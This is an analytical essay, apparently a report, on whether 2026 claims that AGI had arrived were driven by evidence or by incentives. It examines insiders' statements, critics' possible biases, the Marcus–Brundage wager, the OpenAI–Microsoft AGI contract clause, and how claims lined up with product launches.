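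Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made a much clearer financial sacrifice. He resigned that same week over the danger of AI, two months before his shares in the company would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He gained an enormous audience, but he lost the shares whether or not anyone believed him. His resignation is strong evidence that at least some insiders mean their warnings. It isn't evidence that AGI has arrived, because he was warning about a race to build superintelligence, which has yet to be built.

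### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people closest to a technology can be less confident in it than the people who manage or use it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, had studied the engineers and officials behind nuclear missile guidance. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge, the curve starts fairly high for the producers, who know about the guesswork behind their results. It dips into a trough for managers and committed users, who see the results but not the guesswork. It rises again for outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise or prefer a rival technology.

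The statements of September 2026 roughly follow this curve. Pachocki, who ran the research, urged caution. Brockman, an executive, thought AGI had probably arrived but hedged about which model had achieved it. Huang, who supplied the chips, announced it without hedging. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Outside critics such as Marcus were doubtful.

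But Pachocki and Huang were talking about different things. Pachocki doubted that anyone could control the next models, but he had few doubts about their power. He wrote that machine intelligence was starting to exceed that of humans "in transformative ways" and that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue until AI was improving itself. He came closest to doubting AGI claims when he said it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable the models are.

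Financial incentives would produce much the same curve. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion of shares in its own customers, so Huang had both the distance and a financial stake. Separating the two explanations would require accounts from people who rely heavily on Astra but have no financial stake in the claim, not just a handful of famous statements.

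It is also hard to sort people into producers and users, as the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found when she tried it with climate modellers in 2005. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at spotting their models' shortcomings. The same difficulty arises at AI companies, where staff build the models and then work with them all day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees who tried an unreleased model ran into kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. They learned this by using the model, which outsiders can also do once it is released.

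### Honest people can share a mistake

Sincere insiders with early access can still be wrong. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That didn't happen within months, though one anecdote can't show how often insiders are wrong.

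Everything Brockman says about himself is compatible with motivated reasoning. He describes OpenAI's staff embracing each new model and seeing only flaws in the old one, which may partly reflect the work they put into the new one. Making sacrifices for a belief doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since people also make sacrifices for beliefs they hold for bad reasons.

Selection is even harder to rule out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested it to Barfield as a reason why companies and academics disagree. Brockman's story is a good example. In the early 2010s he noticed that his smartest college friends were moving into deep learning and took this as "a very strong signal", and several people he had looked up to at mathematics camp now work at OpenAI. Resignations can also contribute to selection, because when someone as worried as Coxon leaves,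 the remaining staff are on average a little more comfortable with carrying on.

Brockman believed in AGI before there was money in it, which counts against the idea that he is only selling, but a selection effect would produce the same pattern. Agreement among people who already expected AGI when they joined OpenAI is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who started with different expectations.

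## The view that many people gain from denying or postponing AGI

In February 2026, four university academics argued in Nature that current language models already have general intelligence, and tried to explain why so many experts deny it (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Agreement from outside the AI companies, like theirs, should count for more than agreement from within them.

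Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that because no person is perfect or has mastered every field, a machine doesn't have to be perfect or universal either. It also doesn't have to think as people do or be smarter than they are. We judge other people's intelligence by their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and they want us to judge machines the same way.

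Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, lists three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models of early 2026 had reached the second level, and that this was enough.

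They gave three reasons why experts deny that AGI has arrived. Many people work with unclear definitions and confuse AGI with superintelligence. Some fear social upheaval or humans losing their status as uniquely intelligent. Commercial interests also distort the assessment, because industry leaders often set the standard by what would be profitable. These leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which we don't ask of any individual person.

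Confusion about definitions can mislead people who have nothing to gain, so it isn't an incentive. The charge that commercial pressure makes the standard for AGI too strict is odd, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues blame the same pressure for making it too weak. Both could be right, since a firm selling a model benefits from a weak standard and a firm buying one wants reliability. The profit threshold that Microsoft reportedly agreed with OpenAI fits Johnson's complaint, but Johnson names no expert who denies AGI on the basis of such a standard.

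### The 2023 essay and its authors' employer

Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who thinks AGI arrived with language, had made a similar charge in October 2023 with Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they predicted that people would look back on ChatGPT, Bard and their rivals as the first true AGI, much as they now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They based their case on the breadth of the models, which could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, several media and dozens of languages, and could follow instructions for tasks nobody had trained them on.

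They gave four reasons why commentators were reluctant to agree:

- **Doubts about the tests.** They called this scepticism healthy, because developers often tune a model to the very exam it then passes.
- **Commitment to another theory of AI.** They named the linguist Noam Chomsky and Marcus.
- **A wish to keep humans special.** They thought people with this wish might reject any evidence at all.
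- **Worry about the economic consequences.** They found it hard not to hear "economic threat and insecurity" in the complaint that AI merely repackages human intelligence.

The claim that some critics have economic reasons to deny AGI rests on an impression of how they sound. Nobody checked whether the critics with the most to lose were the most sceptical.

The essay also has no matching list of reasons why someone might be eager to announce AGI. According to its byline at publication, Agüera y Arcas led a Google organisation working on AI research, products and infrastructure. Bard was a Google product, and Norvig had been Google's director of research, as Marcus (2023) pointed out in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. A podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), directed the accusation back at the essay, calling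 it "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". If motives can explain reluctance to announce AGI, they can also explain enthusiasm, though none of this makes the essay wrong, and readers could see Agüera y Arcas's job title.

### Who might gain from denial

The best-documented interest in delay belonged to Microsoft, whose agreements with OpenAI, until April 2026, tied rights or payments to the arrival of AGI.

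A law proposed in September 2026 could give every developer a reason to avoid calling its system AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which many people would call AGI. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the definition as covering systems that exceed human ability and doesn't mention matching it. Without the word "match", the ban might not cover a system that only equals human performance.

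An executive's public announcement of AGI would give prosecutors useful evidence. Denying AGI would offer only limited protection, though, because the bill's test is what a system can do, not what its maker calls it. The bill also came 17 days after Huang's post, so it can't explain what anyone said during launch week, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some insiders support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill does contain penalties, but the idea that a firm has denied AGI to escape regulation or liability remains an inference.

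The argument that workers and professions gain from denying AGI is weaker still. Chen and colleagues may be right that fear lies behind some denials, since a translator or a programmer may not want to believe that a machine can do the job. But people who fear for their jobs also have a reason to say loudly that AGI is here, because that is a good argument for protection.

Academics who have backed another method have a more visible stake, and Marcus is the usual example. He is a bestselling author and has founded two AI companies, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argued that language models will not lead to AGI unless developers combine them with symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules. A pure language model that everyone accepted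 as AGI would refute him. But he also said that AI companies have quietly begun to use symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so he could accept that some future product is AGI and still say he had been right about how to build it. He has been predicting the limits of neural networks since 2001, so he probably didn't adopt the view for today's audience, though his reasoning could still be motivated, as with Brockman's early belief in AGI.

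Two pioneers of AGI research, Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, also told Musser that current systems don't qualify as AGI. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself, though some people would call that human-level AI. The two men's stake in the question doesn't explain their answers, because it could motivate either answer. They might hate to see someone else's method get there first, but AGI's arrival would also vindicate researchers whom others once dismissed as cranks.

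Denial also has drawbacks. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, reports that prominent critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have faced increasing online attacks on their work and character. Monroe also asserts that companies orchestrate some of these attacks, which is itself an inference about motive.

### What the Marcus–Brundage wager tests

Critics who bet against AGI have a reason to keep denying it. In 2024 Marcus offered to bet against Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor had offered to raise the stake to $10 million, but Musk did not take the bet.

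Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a wager with Gary Marcus in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate these sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities, and Marcus's real stake is his reputation.

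Marcus and Brundage say that four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". They don't say which task belongs to which group, but the order of the list suggests this division:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, knowing when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
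| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that software can check |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. A panel of judges decides. Developers can do some tailoring, but they may not use ten completely separate systems for the tasks. The guideline is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task.

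An AI that did every ordinary and expert task would score six and lose. Even if it could also convert the proofs, it would need a Pulitzer-calibre pair of books, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery to win. Almost no human could pass, so the wager sets a bar well above the definition of AGI as a match for a well-educated adult. Roytburg nevertheless presented the list as a way to make that definition tangible, and wrote that a well-educated adult can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, although very few can.

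Marcus and Brundage themselves agreed only that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality, which leaves open whether a system with a lower score could be AGI. A win for Marcus would therefore be much weaker evidence about AGI than a win for Brundage.

Marcus has used an easier list. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described an AGI bet with five tasks, including understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing code and converting proofs. None required prize-winning work. The ten-task list mixes two standards because it draws on two earlier essays in which Marcus proposed criteria both for AGI and for "intelligence on par with leading humans". It is easier in one respect, since it leaves out cooking and other physical work.

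Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by citing the list against Huang. Marcus can't have written the list to exclude Astra, because it is 20 months older than Astra and a believer in rapid AI progress signed it. But the list was a poor answer to a claim that AGI had arrived, since a system could fail it and still match most people at most mental work.

At the end of 2025, Marcus judged that no system had completed more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had completed any. That score is out of date. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The judges would have to decide whether a result in pure mathematics counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

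### Replies to the charge of bias

Chen and colleagues accuse some opponents of anthropocentric bias, meaning that they demand things of machines merely because humans have them. Several philosophers objected to this charge in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that it isn't biased to consider where an answer came from, because a large enough look-up table could in principle give the right reply to every typed question without being intelligent. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people are making convincing fakes. Similarly, we know that a person who answers well is using a human brain and that a language model isn't.

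Maudlin's argument justifies asking for more evidence from a machine, but we can't tell from it how much more to ask for. Maudlin said no when another commenter asked whether extremely good performance could ever be enough by itself.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, supports a similar position with a different argument. Vannacci argues that we have no alternative explanation for intelligent behaviour in people, whereas we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and this explains what they do. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition, since engineers build machines out of mechanisms they know. A complete theory of the brain would also seem to disqualify humans. But setting a demanding standard,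 even a mistaken one, isn't evidence that Vannacci gains from denying AGI.

Other critics thought that Chen and colleagues applied their own standard unevenly. Daniel Story noted on the philosophy blog Daily Nous that they define AGI by the tasks humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to ask for tasks that involve a body. Will Conner thought the charge of anthropocentrism unfair because people who tie intelligence to a body don't insist on a human one, and many of them would call some molluscs intelligent. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, complained that Chen and colleagues set the bar low "if it suits them", excusing a model from matching specialists because no human masters every field, although the model has memory and data that no human has. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from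 "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing.

These replies are about what should count as intelligence. Someone could accept or reject any of them without owning shares, fearing for their job or having a bet to win.

### Telling biased denial from honest disagreement

People can also underestimate AI without any motive to do so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters build their reputations on accuracy and gain nothing by playing AI down. However, these forecasts were about AI's progress, not whether to call it AGI.

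Showing that a personal stake influenced someone's denial would require comparing people who use the same definition of AGI and have seen the same evidence but stand to gain different things. If those with the most to lose from AGI were the most likely to deny that it had arrived, bias would be a reasonable explanation. None of the people who allege bias here made this comparison.

The best evidence of whether a particular critic is honest is how the critic treats a standard over time. A critic who published a test before the result was known, would apply it to people too, and accepts the result is probably disagreeing honestly. Dropping a test after a machine passes it is more suspicious, but it can be innocent. For example, someone who once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess well may have learned otherwise.

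What the critic said the test would prove also matters. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig separate critics who doubt that a method will work from critics who insist that a system must also work in a particular way. A critic of the first kind should concede when the system passes a good test. Maudlin never offered to accept performance alone, so he could reject AGI after another record score without breaking his word. Marcus has agreed in writing that eight tasks out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. If the judges award eight and he still sees no strong evidence, a difference over definitions will no longer explain his position well.

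## How a contract gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests in AGI

From 2019 to April 2026, terms that became known as the AGI clause let Microsoft keep some of its rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built AGI. Most stakes in this dispute are hard to value, such as what Huang gains from an enthusiastic post, but outsiders can partly work out how much money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The clause also ended on a known date, so readers can compare what executives said before and after.

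### From a licence to a profit threshold

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it would pay for computing power by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal did not cover AGI. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to OpenAI's Greg Brockman, the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license even its pre-AGI technology.

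The 36-page contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit. It defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A system could meet that definition and still fall far short of the one Brockman's announcement had described, which would master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach".

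OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). The decision belonged to its non-profit board, and a declaration would have restricted Microsoft's access to future technology, according to Fortune (2025). This probably seemed a minor concession to Microsoft in 2019. By 2025 Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion, and Nolan reports that it worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early based on one impressive model.

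A vague definition of AGI helped OpenAI as long as OpenAI applied it. A 2023 agreement reportedly made the definition more specific. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to that report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that this condition came on top of outperforming humans at most valuable work, and that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

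The $100 billion threshold is absurd as a definition of intelligence, but it makes sense as protection for an investor. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on its early investments in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). An investor hoping for that much would not want to lose its rights after earning a tenth of it. So the $100 billion figure probably reflects when Microsoft would accept losing those rights, not anyone's theory of AGI. The definition also left room for argument, because a system might have the "ability" to generate profits long before it earned any, and someone would have to forecast them.

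The one report of the clause affecting research is a Wired article, cited by Fortune, about a debate inside OpenAI over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. Fletcher and Khan suspected that a contractual threshold would reward postponement and vagueness. The debate fits their point about vagueness, because Microsoft could have used a published scale to argue that a model fell short. The report shows that people at OpenAI were thinking about the contract when they discussed a scientific paper, but not that the contract decided what they published.

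### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 the two companies signed new terms, which OpenAI (2025) summarised publicly. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would now have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI, so a declaration no longer threatened what Microsoft valued most. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. Until AGI, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, also had the exclusive right to offer developers access to OpenAI's models.

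Some of the new terms made Microsoft less hostile to a declaration of AGI. It now held about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, so it would gain from any rise in OpenAI's value. It also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to keep its models under a computing limit until OpenAI declared AGI. This limit was far above what the leading models of the time had used, so lifting it would have helped Microsoft little at first.

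The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes the companies for not revealing who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. Early bonds defined the disaster loosely, and after a hurricane in 2008, one reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what a bond covered. Later bonds often relied on something easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie later payments to approval by the US regulator. Nobody had a comparable measure for AGI, so the panel would have had to settle the wider argument over what counts as AGI, with billions of dollars depending on its decision.

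On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't disclose the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it still included the $100 billion threshold.

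The clause appears to have ended two months later. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032 but lose exclusivity. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that wording that the AGI clause had ended. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the research rights, and the full contract is not public. But Brockman told reporters in September that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report that Siegler quotes, so Willison was probably right.

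| Terms | What a declaration of AGI would have changed | Gained from an early declaration | Gained from a late declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI | OpenAI, which alone could decide | Microsoft |
| 2023 (reported) | As before, but only once systems could generate about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI, though the threshold made an early declaration hard to justify | Microsoft |
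| October 2025 | Once the panel agreed, revenue payments and research rights would end; Azure's exclusivity also lasted only until AGI | OpenAI, and Microsoft slightly through its shares and freedom from the computing limit | Microsoft |
| February 2026 | No change from October 2025 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the revenue payments | Neither, as far as the published terms show | Neither, as far as the published terms show |

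### What a year's difference was worth

Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that the original partnership entitled Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. OpenAI had told some shareholders to expect a much lower percentage in later years, but it got a cap instead. The share was still 20% after the April deal, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

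Suppose that the October 2025 terms had stayed in force, and that the panel might have verified AGI either in September 2026 or a year later. Take OpenAI's revenue for the year as $40 billion, about the rate that the Financial Times reported around Astra's launch:

20% × $40 billion = $8 billion

The later verdict would have cost OpenAI $8 billion, all of it paid to Microsoft. This figure assumes that revenue stays flat, although it was growing quickly, that the 20% applies to all of it, and that OpenAI would stop owing more on the day of the verdict. The October terms spread the payments over a longer period, so Microsoft might have received the cash later. The figure excludes the revenue share that Microsoft was also paying OpenAI until April 2026.

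Microsoft's shares in OpenAI reduce the conflict only slightly. If every dollar OpenAI pays out lowers OpenAI's value by a dollar, Microsoft loses 27% of the $8 billion, or about $2.2 billion, as a shareholder. Its net gain from a year's delay is then about $5.8 billion.

The same calculation gives only $0.8 billion for 2024, when OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. The amount at stake grew tenfold, although the percentage stayed the same, because OpenAI's models were selling better, partly because they were more capable. OpenAI therefore had more to gain from a declaration just as one was becoming more plausible, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the evidence.

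The April cap was reportedly $38 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimated saving to OpenAI of $97 billion through 2030, which implies that it would otherwise have paid about $135 billion. So the cap would have removed most of the financial reason to declare AGI even if the clause had survived.

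OpenAI also had reasons not to invoke the clause, and it never publicly did. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and a disputed declaration of AGI would have meant a legal fight with Microsoft, one of its main suppliers.

### What Altman and Nadella said about the term

The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI both played down the idea of AGI while their companies' contract depended on it. In February 2025 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said on a podcast that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". He thought 10% annual growth in the world economy would be a better test. In August OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder found it ironic that two months later the companies made the term central to a new contract worth billions.

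The contradiction is smaller than The Decoder suggests, because people can think a word is too vague to be useful and still have to deal with it in a contract they signed years earlier. Nadella's remark suited Microsoft, since the economy might take many years to meet his test, if it ever did. Altman's remark suited OpenAI less well, because a company's right is harder to enforce when it depends on a term its own chief executive has dismissed. He may simply have meant what he said, but he may also have been trying to smooth the negotiations. Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause at the time and had considered walking away from the talks.

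Altman's and Nadella's later statements match their contractual interests more closely. OpenAI would save money if AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would lose money. In a podcast in late 2025, Altman proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and added "okay, fine, we built AGIs", as Windows Central reported. He then told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", in a profile published in February 2026. Nadella responded, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI", according to *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress*.

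But Altman took it back within days. He told Forbes that he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). Someone preparing to claim billions of dollars under a contract would be unwise to make that retraction. A lawyer may have warned him about the consequences of a literal statement, but there is no evidence of this.

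The two men also used different standards for AGI. Nadella required an effect on the whole economy, whereas Altman thought AGI could arrive without changing the world very much. They might have disagreed in the same way without a contract.

### Musk's argument that GPT-4 was already AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024. According to Fletcher and Khan, one of his filings claimed that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had already reached a form of AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, so a court that accepted that claim could have found that the licence excluded OpenAI's most valuable models.

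In this case, the claim that AGI had arrived came from a competitor trying to win a lawsuit. OpenAI's contract gave it a reason to declare AGI, but only when it chose to, while the lawsuit gave it a reason to deny that AGI had already arrived.

People outside the lawsuit also disagreed about whether models of GPT-4's generation were AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a low score, while a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. The filing is compatible with Musk's 2024 forecast, which Marcus offered to bet against, only if "a form of AGI" is a much lower standard than being smarter than any one human.

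The trial in Musk's lawsuit began the day OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of the clause, which Siegler thought was a coincidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. On 18 May, an advisory jury of nine found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft.

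The case therefore ended before the jurors could consider its merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. Even if they had, they would have been deciding whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him. No court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, so the outcome supports neither side on that question. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW, but the judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult because whether Musk sued too late was a question of fact.

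### Before and after the clause

Speaking to reporters about AGI at Astra's launch in September, Brockman said, "I think we're there," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The clause had ended four months earlier, so OpenAI may have started talking about an "AGI era" once the words no longer had legal consequences. Siegler comes close to this view when he says OpenAI has "absolutely nothing" to lose by using the term in its marketing.

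The clause could have either encouraged or discouraged claims that AGI had arrived, so almost any timing of those claims could be explained after the fact. It offered OpenAI a financial reward for declaring AGI. If the reward had driven what executives said, they should have made their boldest claims before April 2026 and become more cautious afterwards, but Brockman did the opposite. The clause may also have made executives more careful, because Microsoft could have treated a remark by OpenAI's president as the first step in a dispute. Brockman's timing and Altman's quick retraction in February fit that explanation. Altman's original remarks fit it less well, since he made them while the clause was in force.

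Brockman's testimony in the Musk trial is more informative, because he gave it after the clause had ended but before Astra came out. He told the court that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, according to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026). So the end of the clause wasn't enough by itself to make him say AGI had arrived. He said the models were smart but "not fully connected to the world". This matches what he said in September, when he praised Astra for finally being able to use a computer as a person does.

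However, Brockman was testifying against a man whose lawyers had argued that OpenAI built AGI years earlier, so "nearly there" was a safer answer than "yes". That reason for caution mostly disappeared when the judge dismissed the case in May, and by September Brockman was free of both the clause and the trial. Still, one reason to give the testimony extra weight is that he was under oath in court but not in the press briefing.

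By then he also had a much stronger model. Astra was OpenAI's largest training run and the first in which other models played a significant role in supervision, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model his organisation had tested and a significant qualitative advance. Someone could therefore have honestly said 80% in the spring and 100% in September without changing their definition of AGI.

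OpenAI may still have had a contract tied to AGI in September. Amazon agreed in February to invest $15 billion at once and up to $35 billion later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the later sum might depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. The public filings confirm that either a listing or another milestone can trigger the payment, but GeekWire found that the description of the other milestone is blacked out. If OpenAI reaches that milestone, Amazon must pay within five business days. The commitment runs until the end of 2028.

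Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire found somewhat reassuring. His statement still allows a deal that pays out when OpenAI reaches AGI, because such a deal wouldn't stop there. People outside the two companies can't tell whether the hidden milestone is AGI. If it is, OpenAI had $35 billion of investment to gain from reaching it in September, several times what a year's revenue share would have been worth. If it is something else, such as a sales target, it has no bearing on the "AGI era".

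Brockman can't have been trying to end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, because by September those payments no longer depended on AGI. The before-and-after comparison suggests that the clause had made OpenAI's leaders more careful, but the evidence is weak because Astra arrived in the same few months. A better test would look at executives whose companies never had such a clause. If they also went from "not yet" to "it's here" between the spring and September of 2026, better models would be the likelier cause. Huang can't be used in this test because he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved.

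## Whether AGI claims follow product launches and share prices

If executives announce AGI mainly to sell things, their announcements should come when they have something to sell. The table lists prominent statements since 2023, including some that play AGI down, next to what each firm was launching, selling or raising money for at the time. Release dates up to December 2025 come from the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026).

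| Date | Speaker and statement | Definition used | What the firm was launching, selling or raising money for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Altman: GPT-4 is "still flawed, still limited" | None | OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March |
| October 2023 | Agüera y Arcas of Google: ChatGPT, Bard and their rivals are the first true AGI | Breadth of topics, tasks, media and languages | Google offered Bard, and released Gemini in December |
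| January 2025 | Altman: "confident we know how to build AGI" | AGI as OpenAI had "traditionally understood it" | OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January |
| August 2025 | Altman: AGI is "not a super useful term" | None | OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August |
| Late 2025 | Altman: AGI "kinda went whooshing by" | None | OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December |
| February 2026 | Altman: "we basically have built AGI", then, days later, only in a "spiritual" sense | None | OpenAI announced $110 billion of funding on 27 February |
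| February 2026 | Nadella: not "anywhere close to AGI" | A large effect on the world economy | Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI |
| March 2026 | Huang: "I think we've achieved AGI" | An AI that can build a company worth over $1 billion | Nvidia sold chips for running AI agents |
| April–May 2026 | Brockman, in court: 80% of the way to AGI | None | OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit |
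| 26 August 2026 | Huang: AGI achieved "for many tasks", but such milestones are "kind of senseless" | None | Nvidia reported its results and forecast 70% growth |
| 1 September 2026 | Altman: AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term", but "sort of" here | None | OpenAI was about to launch Astra and was preparing to go public |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman: "I think we're there" | None | OpenAI launched Astra |
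| 6 September 2026 | Huang: "AGI has arrived" | None | Nvidia had supplied Astra's chips and had more on the way |

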